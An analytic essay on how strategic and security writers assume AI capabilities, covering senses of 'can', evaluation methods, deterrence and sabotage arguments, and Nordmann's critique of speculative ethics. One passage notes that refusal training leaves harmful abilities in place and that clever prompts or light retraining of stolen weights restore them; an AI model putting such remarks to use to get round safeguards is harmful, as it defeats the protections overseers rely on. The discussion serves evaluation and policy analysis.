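# Checking whether AI can do what strategic and security analyses assume

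## What does it mean to assume that an AI can do something?

Strategic and security analysts often suppose that artificial intelligence (AI) can perform some task and work out what would follow, without first showing that it can. This is *conditional analysis*. For example, if AI could find missile submarines at sea, a state might lose its *second-strike force*, the nuclear weapons it expects to keep after an attack and could use to retaliate. If AI could guide a novice through laboratory work, more people could make a biological weapon. The supposition that AI can do the task is the *capability assumption*, which analysts sometimes state and sometimes leave unsaid. A *capability claim* goes further, because a developer, researcher or official asserts that some AI system can do the task. A *feasibility check* is any procedure for finding out whether a capability assumption is true, or could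 become true by a given date.

It is reasonable to analyze what would follow if an AI had some capability, just as it is reasonable for military planners to prepare for wars they think unlikely. But when someone uses the analysis to decide whether to spend money or pass a law, it matters whether the assumption is true. A government can waste years guarding against a capability that does not exist, or dismiss one that already exists or soon will.

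### One argument, taken apart

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society where work on AI security would matter most. A national deterrence strategy ranked first in importance. The strategy would protect the weights of the most advanced models, which are the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run a model. These weights are the product of billions of dollars of research and may confer strategic advantage. Private companies hold them, and the United States has never said how it would respond if a state stole or sabotaged them, so an adversary may reasonably expect to get away with it. On this argument, the government should decide on a response and declare part of it publicly.

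The capability assumption here is that advanced models have military or intelligence uses, or soon will. The step from capability to harm is that a rival could steal the weights and use them this way, and that American silence makes the theft more tempting. The recommendation is the declared posture.

Part of the recommendation would hold even if the assumption were false, since weights that cost billions are worth guarding even if their only use is commercial. But treating them as a strategic asset, with the threats of retaliation that go with that, is justified only if the assumption is true. Acting on a false assumption would also carry risks. Gekker and colleagues themselves warn that naming AI assets as strategic targets could advertise both their value and their vulnerability.

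An analysis can be right about what an AI can do and still be wrong about the harm that will follow. Gekker and colleagues give the example of WannaCry, the ransomware that spread around the world in 2017. It relied on a single leaked hacking capability, but the damage also depended on North Korea's aims, how Britain's National Health Service had built its computer systems, and Bitcoin having matured. An analyst who understood only the leaked tool would have predicted the damage poorly.

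A recommendation can also be conditional on a capability. An *if-then commitment* is a promise to apply a stated safeguard if tests show that a model has a stated capability. Whoever makes one can wait to find out whether the capability exists, but must already decide how to test for it.

### Capability and intent

Defence analysts have an adage that threat equals capability times intent. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces it to a 1958 paper on disarmament by J. David Singer, where it reads:

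threat-perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Because capability and intent are multiplied, the perceived threat falls to zero if either of them does. Singer focused on capability, and concluded that states should hand their weapons to the United Nations rather than dismantle them. Greenhough points out that intent disappeared instead, when the Soviet Union fell.

In Singer's 1958 version of the adage, the perception of threat is estimated capability times estimated intent. Later versions leave out "perception" and "estimated". Without "estimated", capability starts to look like a quantity that one can measure directly.

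For much of the Cold War, that was a tolerable simplification. Analysts could photograph missiles and count tank divisions, but they had to infer intentions. Mathematical models also treated the two separately. *Mathematical modeling of the effects of "capability" and "intent" on the stability* (Saperstein, 1994) describes a long tradition of equations for the growth of military capability and a separate, more recent line of models for relations between states, which stand in for intent.

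With AI, capability is the harder factor to establish. Nobody can photograph a model's ability to break into a computer network, and even its developer has to find out by testing. Intent is often easier, since there are plainly criminals who would like to extort money from a power company. So an analyst who keeps the old habit will argue carefully about who wants to do harm and simply assume the capability. The deterrence argument does this to some extent. Gekker and colleagues cite, among other evidence, the American intelligence community's 2024 threat assessment, which named AI as a priority target for foreign intelligence services. That is good evidence that other states want the weights, but not of what the weights would let them do.

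### Five senses of "can"

Much of the trouble lies in the word "can", which covers claims of very different strength. From weakest to strongest:

1. *Permitted*: no law of nature or mathematical theorem forbids it.
2. *Demonstrated*: some system has done it once.
3. *Reliable*: a system does it dependably after good *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can on a test, through prompts, tools, training and repeated attempts.
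4. *Affordable*: the relevant actor can get it done at a cost they can bear.
5. *Effective*: it works against an opponent who adapts. Success at a task in real conditions, against such an opponent, is *operational effectiveness*.

In a hypothetical case, an AI breaks into a power company's network. This is clearly *permitted*, because people have broken into networks before and no known law of nature stops a program from doing the same. But no known law of nature stops another program from keeping it out either, so "can" in this sense implies almost nothing about whether an AI could break into a particular company's network in a particular year.

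Suppose that a laboratory builds a copy of the company's network and its AI breaks in. The break-in is then *demonstrated*, but the strength of this evidence depends on how many attempts the laboratory made. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every word fragment at random. This program has some chance of writing any text that a language model can write, including a working attack, but nobody would say that it knows how to break into a network. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability by the probability that a model solves a given problem within a fixed computing budget. Below a tiny threshold, ε, success is practically impossible. Above a higher threshold, δ, the model solves the problem dependably, and the paper counts it as having the capability. Between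 the two thresholds, the model sometimes solves the problem.

A system is *reliable* if its success rate on networks of this kind reaches a threshold, δ, which somebody has to choose. For adding up invoices, we would want δ to be close to 1. Harding and Sharadin remark that for harmful tasks, success in a single situation may be cause for concern.

Failures need to be interpreted as carefully as successes. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats capability as a stable pattern across groups of similar test items. It warns against treating one failed item as evidence of a missing capability, because the model may have failed by chance, the question may have been ambiguous, or the scoring software may have misread the answer. This is one reason why showing that a capability is absent (*ruling out*) is usually harder than showing that it is present (*ruling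 in*). A few well-controlled successes can rule a capability in, but even a hundred failures may only mean that the testers wrote bad prompts.

Whether the break-in is *affordable* depends on who is attempting it. A state can pay for months of computing and a team of specialists to steer the system, but a gang of extortionists may not be able to. Gekker and colleagues note that the same capability leads to different outcomes in the hands of states, criminals, terrorists or activists. A useful measure is *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have. If the gang could hire a human hacker for less, the AI changes little. Here the ability also belongs to a person using the model. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what a particular user can do with it, and observe that inexperienced programmers might manage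 to create malware with a model that could not create it alone. The order of the five senses is only rough, because a patient attacker with money for a thousand attempts does not need a *reliable* system.

Unless, that is, somebody is watching. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and that each failure gives the company a chance *d* of noticing the attacker and shutting them out for good. Each attempt then ends in one of three ways: entry, with probability *p*; discovery, with probability (1 − *p*)*d*; or neither, in which case the attacker tries again. The chance of getting in before being caught is

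*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

Suppose *p*, the chance that each attempt succeeds, is 1%. On the laboratory's copy, where nobody is on guard, 300 independent attempts will produce at least one success about 95% of the time. On the live network, if the company notices 5% of failures, the attacker's chance of getting in before being noticed is only about 17%. If the company responds by learning to notice half of failures, that chance drops to 2%. A system that succeeded on half its attempts would still get in about two times out of three against the improved defense. These figures are made up, and a real defender would also repair the flaws, which lowers *p* as well. But they show how an AI can succeed in the laboratory and still be of little use to an attacker in the field, and how a better model could quickly change that.

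Now imagine a policy paper that runs as follows. AI can break into power companies. Anyone who can break into a power company can black out a city. So criminal gangs can now black out cities, and the government should order every power company off the public internet within a year. If the only evidence for the opening sentence is the laboratory's one success, its "can" means *demonstrated*. The conclusion is about gangs, and about companies with staff on duty, so it needs *affordable* and *effective*. Keep to the weak sense throughout and the order to the power companies has no support. Keep to the strong sense and nobody has established the first premise. The argument seems to work only because the word changes meaning on the way, a fault that logicians call equivocation. (The second sentence also smuggles in a further capability, since getting into a company's network is a different task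 from switching off its substations.)

The company's head of security can make the same mistake in reverse, by concluding from the laboratory system's failed attack on the live network last month that AI cannot break into power companies and that there is nothing to do. The failure shows only that this system was not *effective* against that network on that occasion. It may still be *reliable* against a less watchful company, and the next system may have a higher *p*. Even a weak "can" is enough to justify some measures. For example, one demonstrated break-in is reason enough to repair the flaw that the system used.

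### What "trying" means for a model

Calling a system *reliable* leaves open what it is reliable at and under what conditions. Harding and Sharadin answer with an idea that philosophers have long applied to people, that a person who would do something if they tried is able to do it. (This is called the conditional analysis of ability, and it is unrelated to the similarly named "if" of the security analyst.) Their version for models requires some set of background conditions, such as the wording of the prompt and the way the software picks each word, under which a conditional holds reliably across many test items. The conditional is that if the best explanation of the model's output is that the output is directed at the task, then the model succeeds at it.

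The clause about explanation rules out right answers produced in the wrong way. A model told to answer 57 to every question will be correct when asked for 23 + 34, without adding anything. Subtler versions of this problem have occurred in real evaluations. Harding and Sharadin cite work showing that BERT, an early language model, owed much of its high score on tests of logical inference to shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. They also cite a study that found GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect.

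One proposed way to tell whether a model is "trying" is to change the input and watch the output. Changes that matter to the task should alter the answer, and other changes should not. If a model is adding 23 and 34, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, but rewording the question as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. For a network break-in, the laboratory could move the security flaw to another machine and see whether the AI finds a new way in. It could then restore the network, rename all the computers and see whether the AI can still get in by the original route. An AI that fails both tests may have been repeating a published attack. The evaluator discards outputs that are not attempts at the task and scores the rest, with less confidence in the score when fewer remain.

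Harding and Sharadin use "trying" in a minimal sense that does not credit models with a will. They acknowledge that the test has limits. It cannot distinguish between two abilities that always produce the same behaviour. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input matters, so no neutral change is available for comparison. Behaviour alone also never fully establishes what a model was doing, so they think researchers will sometimes have to look inside it.

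The hardest case is a model that never tries. Developers commonly train models on human judgements of their answers, partly to make them decline harmful requests. On Harding and Sharadin's account, this training mostly changes how often a model attempts a harmful task and leaves the ability in place, which fits how easily clever prompts or a little further training bring the behaviour back. If the training worked perfectly and no prompt could ever draw out an attempt, "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true, even though we would want to say that the ability had gone. Harding and Sharadin are unsure whether the sentence has a definite truth value in that case. They suggest also requiring that some suitable action be practically available to the model, meaning that it has a fair probability of producing text that carries the action out.

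The repair helps less than it might for security purposes, because what is available depends on who holds the model. A member of the public can change only the prompt, but a state that has stolen the weights can retrain them, so that state's opponents can learn very little from a perfect record of refusals. Strictly, Harding and Sharadin count the retrained model as a new one, but they accept that bringing out an ability with a small amount of retraining is evidence that the original had it.

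They also distinguish a general ability from an ability in a particular setting. A model behind a flawless content filter keeps its general ability to write malware but lacks that ability as deployed. Conversely, an AI that has only memorised one published attack has no general ability to break into networks, but it is a danger to every power company that still runs the system the attack targets.

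### Capability, deployment and effect

Even a capability that is real in a strong sense may not have affected the world yet. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three stages: the capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; people build it into widely used products and workflows; and it begins to have measurable effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states. American factories took up electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. The gap between the first two stages, at least, can be much shorter, as when ChatGPT gained 100 million users within two months. Forecasters who seem to disagree may have different stages in mind, so a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect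 on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

The stages track how far a capability has spread, not how strong a "can" it supports. A system may have millions of users without being *reliable* at the task in question, and a model that has never been released may already be *effective*. Sarma and colleagues argue that security measures should respond to the first stage, because a dangerous capability can do damage before it is in wide use. Policies on jobs and schooling can wait until economic effects appear. The power company example illustrates why security measures should come sooner, since one attacker with one copy of the model is enough, even if there is no market for it.

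Waiting for the first stage assumes that someone will notice it. Sarma and colleagues doubt that controlled tests can always show whether a model has the broad, real-world capabilities that cause the most concern. Officials therefore tend to use a *proxy*, an easily measured stand-in for the capability, such as a benchmark score or the amount of computing used to train the model. Sarma and colleagues call thresholds based on training inputs crude. The same amount of computing can produce models of different ability, developers can deliberately stay just under a threshold, and outsiders often cannot verify how much computing was used.

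## How do published analyses treat the question of whether AI can do it?

Most people who write about AI and national security do not test AI systems. They want to know what a capability would do to armies, alliances or hospitals, so they make an assumption about whether AI will have it. Some assume that AI can think as well as anyone could wish, and ask what limits would remain. Others assume a rate of progress, start from an AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, or take a single capability and trace its effects. The choice of assumption affects which doubts a reader will notice.

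### Unlimited brainpower, limited information

In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), Burdette and six co-authors at RAND, an American policy research institute, divide warfare into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and cyber offense against cyber defense. Their main assumption is that AI "removes human brainpower as a bottleneck", as ScienceBlog put it in *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, but leaves the other constraints in place. Even a superintelligent AI cannot analyze information it does not have, or escape the basic limits on reasoning under uncertainty. The enemy also has AI and uses it to hide.

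This assumption lets the RAND team reach conclusions without saying how intelligent AI will become, or when. For example, Burdette and colleagues expect armies to keep *mission command*, in which senior leaders set the goals and local units decide how to reach them. They do not expect an AI at headquarters to make every decision, or swarms of drones to make their own, because headquarters and units at the front each know things the other does not, and more intelligence at both ends would not change that. This conclusion would hold even if AI turned out much weaker than the report supposes, since armies already use mission command for the same reason.

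The conclusion about quantity and quality is less secure. It relies on the Lanchester square law, a model of attrition from the First World War era, in which a force's strength is the lethality of each aircraft times the square of the number of aircraft. ScienceBlog describes a contest between 300 autonomous jets, each nine times as lethal as its opponents, and 950 cheaper drones. The jets have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones win with 950², or 902,500. The ratio of nine comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet had roughly that advantage over the American P-51 Mustang. The RAND team suggests that no side is likely to do much better against a sophisticated opponent.

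Price is then the deciding factor. The report estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter would. If each of the 300 jets cost as much as a J-20 and each drone as much as the robotic fighter, the winning side would have spent about a third less than the losing side.

But the calculation assumes that cheap drones can fight nearly as well as the historical ratio implies. At that price, drones are no longer the better buy if each jet is more than about 22 times as lethal as a drone (4.7², because the square law squares the advantage in numbers). Drones that an enemy could easily jam or fool might fall short of that threshold. The 1945 ratio does not rule this out, because both of those aircraft had human pilots. The square law also assumes that every aircraft can find and fire at the enemy, which is another assumption about capability.

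A single assumption about AI's intelligence also groups together abilities that may arrive years apart. In the report, better cyber defense depends on AI writing software with far fewer flaws, while better deception depends on AI coordinating decoys, fake radio traffic and troop movements timed for gaps in satellite coverage. An air force choosing its next aircraft needs to know which of these abilities it can count on, and by when. Burdette and colleagues call their assessment preliminary and conclude only that the American military "might need to change" how it operates, which is about as strong a conclusion as their method can support.

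### A century of science every decade

Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), who work at OpenAI, interviewed senior figures in American national security for *AI and International Security*. They assume, as a hypothetical, that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Under this assumption, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years beyond where planners had expected it to be when the last of the twelve retires, and it would reach that point before that submarine first deploys.

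The arithmetic is simple. If progress speeds up by a factor *k* in 2030 and stays at that pace, then in a later year *t* science will have reached the level that people had expected for the year

2030 + *k*(*t* − 2030)

With *k* = 10, science in 2040 stands where people had expected it to stand in 2130. Pruet and colleagues do not give dates for the submarine, but their fifty years fits a boat that first deploys in 2040 and serves for forty years, until 2080. Other values of *k* give other results for the same boat:

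| Speed-up from 2030 | Science in 2040 matches what people expected for | Science reaches the level expected for 2080 in |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2050 | 2055 |
| 3 times | 2060 | 2047 |
| 5 times | 2080 | 2040 |
| 10 times | 2130 | 2035 |

So the warning doesn't require a factor as large as ten. Even if the pace of progress only doubled, the boat would face the sensors expected in its retirement year after fifteen years of service, with twenty-five still to go. When an assumption is stated as a number, a skeptic can substitute a different number and see what changes.

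The weak point in the example is its unit, "a year of progress", because nobody can say what that contains in undersea sensing. A century of progress might not produce a sensor that can find a quiet submarine, or the first year might produce one. The example also speeds up only sensing, though the same AI might help submarine designers make their boats harder to find. Developing a sensor also requires trials at sea. If those take half the development time, an AI that did the other half instantly would only double the pace. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to eliminate nine-tenths of the time, which would probably mean replacing most of the trials with simulation.

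Pruet and colleagues do not derive the factor of ten. They quote the chief executive of Microsoft, whose goal is to compress the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. That is the same factor, but it is a company's ambition. But they also cite a warning from Kapoor and Narayanan that AI could slow science down if it made good predictions from wrong theories and so kept researchers attached to them. They think that the case for a substantial speed-up gets stronger every day, but that there are very few measurements of the speed-up and no sound way to project it forward.

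This is why most of the paper is about questions. A table lists twelve technical uncertainties and what depends on the answers. One is when and how AI will accelerate militarily important science, which determines when military strength will shift. Another is how far AI will lower the resources needed for cyber, chemical and biological attacks. A third is whether AI can infer protected information from unprotected information, in which case current security measures would fail without any theft. Pruet and colleagues ask AI developers to help reduce these uncertainties, as nuclear scientists once supplied the technical facts behind theories of deterrence. They add that studying finished models is not enough, because useful warnings require looking ahead.

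Analysts rarely list what they do not know and say who might find out, and it is helpful when they do. But a developer could answer only some of these questions. A laboratory can measure how much a model helps with a cyberattack, but testing models cannot establish whether computing power will become "a decisive resource for national power", because that depends on what other states do. The two new measures the paper proposes are a country's sustained output from running AI models and the time it would need to redirect computing power in an emergency. Both are proxies that would show how much AI a country can run, but not what the AI can do.

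The paper also assumes, without treating it as uncertain, that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, will solve any challenge for which success can be measured, given enough computing power and data. It presents this as a lesson of recent history. No failure could refute the claim, because any failure could be blamed on too little computing power or data. The claim amounts to "can" only in the weak sense of *permitted*. In practice, enough data may be hard to get. A navy that wanted to train a system to find foreign submarines, for example, would need many recordings of them, which the other side takes most care to deny it.

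### Starting from the end

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts from the point where a state is close to building superintelligence, defined as "AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks", and argues about what states would do then. The AI Safety Newsletter, published by the institute that Hendrycks directs, summarizes the argument in an issue also titled *Superintelligence Strategy*. A state that built a superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security if it kept control of it, and everyone's security if it lost control. Rivals would therefore probably threaten sabotage or carry it out, and the threat alone might be enough to stop the project. The argument is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to strike first. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists the means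 of sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors have in mind, from cyberattacks on data centers to physical strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure that training requires.

This kind of argument can be made without checking whether any particular weapon is feasible, because the AI is capable by definition. If an AI is better than people at nearly everything, it is presumably better at designing weapons, and one of those weapons might be decisive. In a Lawfare podcast episode about the paper, one speaker imagined a missile defense so good that it reduced the other side's second-strike force and ended mutual assured destruction.

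But only the design of such a shield is a cognitive task. A state would still have to manufacture the interceptors, install them and trust them against an enemy with every reason to build decoys. A design alone therefore gives the state a *permitted* capability, and ending deterrence would take an *effective* one. Burdette and colleagues also assume a very powerful AI, yet they expect confusion and deception to persist in war. Some of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about who has the AI. Both sides have it in the RAND report, while Hendrycks and colleagues worry about the period when only one side does. An opponent without AI may not manage to adapt at all.

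The sabotage argument also depends on the advantage arriving suddenly, or at least on the fear that it will. Pruet and colleagues compare two simple cases in which one state leads in AI and another is permanently behind. If the benefits come gradually, the weaker state loses by attacking and can wait without suffering an unacceptable loss. If AI quickly confers a decisive advantage, the weaker state has a stronger incentive to attack before that happens. Pruet and colleagues suggest one way a sudden jump might occur. Some military moves are traps that look attractive for several steps before turning out badly. A planner who can see as far as the bad step can set such traps, and an opponent whose planning stops just short of it will keep falling into them. A small improvement in planning could then make a large and sudden difference.

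The sabotage argument could correctly predict how states will behave even if its assumption about AI capability is false, because states act on what they expect. A government that believes its rival is about to build a superintelligence may bomb the data center even if the project would have failed. But if the assumption is false, the argument is bad advice, because states that followed it would take on the danger of threatening each other's data centers over a machine that nobody can build.

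Other writers who start from the end state predict it instead of treating it as a hypothetical. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a Marine Corps University Press article, Zweibelson (2026) expects AI to exceed human cognitive ability within a decade or less and says this will cause "immediate and total disruption" of strategic thought. The article combines a forecast of capability with a forecast of effects, so it is of little use to a reader who doubts either one.

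### From one capability to its effects

Gekker and colleagues want analysts to work in the opposite direction, from a specific capability to what it might cause. In their report on AI security, they propose *implications analysis*, which the experts they consulted ranked eighth among priorities for cost-effectiveness. An analyst would take an offensive cyber capability, such as a technique for exploiting software flaws, and hypothesize how it could lead to economic, political or social harm once somebody developed and used it. The aim is to anticipate plausible consequences before the capability spreads.

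Existing methods do not trace technical findings through to their strategic consequences. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, for example, which security staff use to rate software flaws, does not measure what happens to a country when an attacker exploits one. Gekker and colleagues argue that technical assessment, strategic analysis and policy evaluation are done separately, which makes a case like WannaCry hard to foresee. They also acknowledge that the links between a capability and its consequences will often be associations and trends. Nobody can observe the world in which the capability never appeared, so analysts will have to reason about counterfactuals and compare similar cases.

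Writing out each step of a pathway makes it easier for readers to dispute particular steps. It also guards against the common mistake of assuming that a story made of likely steps is itself likely. If a pathway has five steps, each with an independent 70% chance of holding, the whole pathway has only about a 17% chance of holding. The opposite mistake is to dismiss a harm after refuting one pathway to it, when there may be a dozen others.

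The method can hide how little is known about its first step, whether AI has the capability that the rest of the analysis assumes. An analyst may spend months studying hospitals, markets and electricity grids but write only one sentence about that capability. Gekker and colleagues motivate their proposal partly with analysis suggesting that AI systems are beginning to discover new vulnerabilities, exploit them and adapt to defenses. Each of these claims might be true of one test or of attacks on live networks, and the difference would affect every later step. A capability *demonstrated* once in a laboratory should therefore get a separate pathway, with smaller or less certain effects at the end than the pathway for a capability that is *effective* against working defenders.

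### Tools from intelligence analysis

Long before AI, intelligence analysts had to reason from things they could not check, and they have standard procedures for it. In a *key assumptions check*, an analyst writes down the current conclusion and lists every premise that must be true for it to hold, including those that seemed too obvious to mention. For each premise, the analyst asks why anyone believes it, how confident they are, when it would fail, and how the conclusion would change if it did. The analyst then makes a short list of the premises essential to the conclusion, together with the evidence that would cast doubt on them.

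In *what-if analysis*, the analyst supposes that a surprising event has already happened and works backward to explain how it could have come about. This avoids an argument over whether the event is likely, which can otherwise take up the entire meeting. Working backward also produces a list of earlier events to watch for. Pruet and colleagues do the first half of this in their submarine scenario, where they suppose that sensing speeds up tenfold and describe the world afterward. The second half would be to explain what must happen before 2030 for that speedup to occur, and which of those events an outsider could see.

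RAND developed *assumption-based planning* for people who already have a plan. The planners look for assumptions that are both load-bearing, meaning the plan would have to change if they failed, and vulnerable, meaning they could fail within the plan's lifetime. They then choose *signposts*, which are observable events that would show an assumption starting to fail, *shaping actions* to help keep the assumption true, and *hedging actions* to prepare in case it fails anyway. For a navy that will rely on missile submarines until 2080, the assumption that they stay hard to find is certainly load-bearing. A signpost might be a rival ordering a new type of sensor in large numbers. Research into quieter boats would be a shaping action, and keeping other nuclear forces in good order would be a hedging action.

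These procedures work only on premises that somebody thinks to write down. An essay in Military Strategy Magazine borrows the historian Francis Gavin's phrase "unspoken assumptions" and proposes that strategists have one about AI, that intelligence can exist outside a brain. This is a fair example of a premise too obvious to mention, but few security analyses depend on it. A program that can break into a power company is a threat whether or not it counts as intelligent.

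### Checking the sabotage argument

The argument from *Superintelligence Strategy* is a good subject for a key assumptions check, because its conclusion is clear. If a state comes close to building a superintelligence, its rivals will threaten or carry out sabotage, and this may deter the state from trying. For that to follow, at least five things have to be true:

1. Some project could produce a superintelligence, or rivals believe that it could.
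2. Rivals would find out in time to act.
3. Rivals would expect the result to be decisive or uncontrollable.
4. Sabotage would delay the project by long enough to matter.
5. Rivals would prefer sabotage to their other options.

On the first premise, Hendrycks and colleagues point out that AI researchers now anticipate superintelligence. Experts' expectations are weaker evidence than a test, but they are enough to support the second half of the premise, because governments listen to experts.

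The second premise is harder to defend in all cases. A rival can see a huge training site from space and can bomb it. But one of the twelve uncertainties in the OpenAI paper is whether AI will enable significant discoveries inside a data center with very little for outsiders to observe. If the decisive work can happen in a modest building, the rival may learn of it too late to stop it.

Whether rivals would expect a decisive result depends on whether AI improves gradually or abruptly. Waiting would look safer to them if new models improved steadily and without surprises. A model that suddenly outperformed all earlier ones would make waiting look riskier, regardless of what it could do in a war.

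As for delay, destroying a data center destroys machines, but the researchers who know how to train the model survive, and copies of the model may survive elsewhere. Pruet and colleagues note that algorithms have been improving very fast. If that lets developers train a given model with less and less computing power, the next attempt to train it will need a smaller data center, which is a smaller target.

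The last premise fails if another option looks better than sabotage. Sabotaging a nuclear power's infrastructure risks war. A state that could steal the model's weights might prefer to, since that would give it the capability as well as end its rival's lead. Or it might negotiate.

The next step is to remove each premise in turn. The prediction of sabotage can still hold without an actual superintelligence, as long as rivals believe in one, but it fails if detection comes too late or sabotage doesn't work, however powerful the AI is. The argument therefore depends mostly on what spies and saboteurs can do, and doubting superintelligence is not enough to refute it. The list of premises also shows what to watch for, including whether states can detect a large training run from outside, whether the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls quickly, and whether the leading developer's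 advantage grows or shrinks with each new model.

### Why analysts do not wait for proof

The main argument against establishing a capability before writing about its consequences is that preparation often takes longer than the warning allows. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises in which participants responded to an imagined robot insurgency. Participants stressed capabilities and resilience built up before the crisis, including rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, tougher critical infrastructure and a detailed response plan. A government can't put any of these in place in a week. The exercises offer some evidence about which preparations are slow, but they don't show that such an insurgency could happen, since the organizers wrote it into the scenario.

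Cryptography offers a precedent for preparing before a capability exists. In 1994 Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a large quantum computer break much of the encryption in common use. About two decades later, although no such computer existed, the American standards agency, NIST, began a competition to find replacements. Pruet and colleagues cite its reasoning that an adversary could record encrypted messages straight away and read them once the computer was built. Organizations would also have needed many years to switch, even with good replacements available. Waiting for a working quantum computer would have exposed both the messages already recorded and those sent during the switch.

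The precedent only partly supports the submarine example. Shor had proved that the attack would work if somebody built the machine, so only the engineering was in question. Nobody has a comparable proof that faster science leads to a sensor that finds submarines. Both cases do involve a long lead time. Pruet and colleagues argue that much of the dispute over when far more capable AI will arrive has narrowed to two years versus ten, and that both are short compared with the time security institutions take to change. Resolving that dispute would therefore make little difference to some decisions.

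They also see an easily overlooked risk in waiting. If scientists cannot say whether AI will disrupt present defenses, expensive measures to adapt look premature, and governments do nothing. A government that does nothing is betting that the capability will not arrive, without having examined the odds, even though inaction can feel like caution.

The other argument for analyzing consequences first is that feasibility checks take money and specialists' time, and there are too many conceivable capabilities to check them all. Likelihood alone is a poor guide to which ones to check. Suppose a government can pay for one careful study, either of whether AI can draft convincing routine correspondence for a foreign ministry or of whether AI can infer the location of secret facilities from public data. The correspondence is the more likely capability, but the answer would change almost nothing the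 government does. The study of secret facilities might well find nothing, but a positive result would force the government to reconsider how it hides things. The government would need a conditional analysis to see that the second study is the better use of its money.

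## What goes wrong when the assumption is forgotten?

An analyst who writes "suppose that AI could find missile submarines" is making an assumption, but the same analyst or someone else may later treat it as a fact. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann described this mistake in *If and Then* (2007), which criticized the ethics of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Nanotechnology enthusiasts were promising molecular factories, brain implants and the end of aging.

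### How an "if" becomes a "then"

Nordmann calls the faulty pattern an "if-and-then" statement. It starts with a technology that might be possible and ends with a consequence that "demands immediate attention", treating an improbable future as inevitable. One of his examples is about aging. It is reasonable to say that if we could ever conquer aging, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. In the faulty version, anyone who doubts that research will conquer aging soon is already complicit in murder, so everyone has a duty to support the research, however remote its chances.

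Premise by premise, his argument against this kind of reasoning is roughly this:

1. Writers on ethics suppose a technology that nobody has built and that may be possible only in theory.
2. They work out a consequence that would be serious if the technology existed.
3. They present that consequence as a problem for today, without having shown that the technology is likely.
4. People have only so much attention to give to ethical problems.
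5. Attention that goes to incredible futures is therefore lost to technologies that are already changing people's lives.

Nordmann concludes that ethicists should start from the present. They should ask how credible a promised technology is and whether it would solve a problem that anyone has. His example of a neglected technology is deep-brain stimulation, which uses implanted electrodes to relieve tremors and severe depression. Ethicists focused on machines that might one day read thoughts, although deep-brain stimulation was already affecting patients' movements and moods in disturbing ways.

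Much of Nordmann's paper is about how writers go from calling something "possible" to calling it "pressing" without evidence. Some confuse what the laws of nature allow with what engineers can build. This is the difference between a *permitted* capability and all the stronger kinds. Others reverse the burden of proof. Nordmann quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2006 that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI makes "a big assumption" that could well be false, and that we should therefore consider the alternative. Nordmann objects that failing to rule something out is not evidence for it.

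Forecasts can also go wrong when they extrapolate from past progress. According to the draft minutes of a workshop on brain-computer interfaces, paralyzed patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, about four years later. With "a similar rate of progress", the minutes continued, patients might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020. But neither of the two ways to read "a similar rate" gives that result. If it means adding 38 bits a minute every four years, patients would reach about 22 letters a minute by 2020. If it means multiplying the speed by twenty every four years, they would reach almost 180,000 letters a minute, more than 200 times as fast as anyone talks.

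Nordmann was right to distrust the date. He also doubted that researchers were on any path toward speech-like communication of thoughts, but the record on that is more mixed. In 2023 a team at Stanford reported an implant that let a woman who could no longer speak clearly produce 62 words a minute, a bit under half the speed of conversation. The implant decoded her attempted mouth movements, not her thoughts, but for her the practical result was much the same as what the workshop had hoped for.

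He cites global warming as an example of how to do this properly. People first convinced themselves that the trend was real, or at least highly plausible, and only then looked for ways to slow it, and he says nobody was calling for an ethics of life under water.

Nordmann also argues that we cannot intelligibly imagine ourselves as something other than human, and so cannot judge whether "enhanced" people would be better off. This objection has no bearing on most security questions, because they concern things we can intelligibly imagine, such as a sensor that finds submarines.

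### Replies, and what changes when technology arrives quickly

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that the concern about speculation is a distraction. If ethicists refused to discuss anything too speculative, scientists would have no guidance while their work was still taking shape, and some of the most important ethical projects would never begin. In her view, ethicists should focus on how to bring about as much of what is valuable as possible, so an unlikely development can deserve attention if enough depends on it.

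This is a good answer to the scarcity argument. Scarce attention should go where it does the most good, and that need not be the nearest problem. But anyone who follows Roache's advice has to compare possible futures, which requires some estimate of how likely each one is, and the if-and-then writer leaves that estimate out. Nordmann and Rip (2009) make a related point in *Mind the gap revisited*. Some ethicists had argued that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being caught unprepared. Nordmann and Rip answer that this ignores the other questions those ethicists could have been working on.

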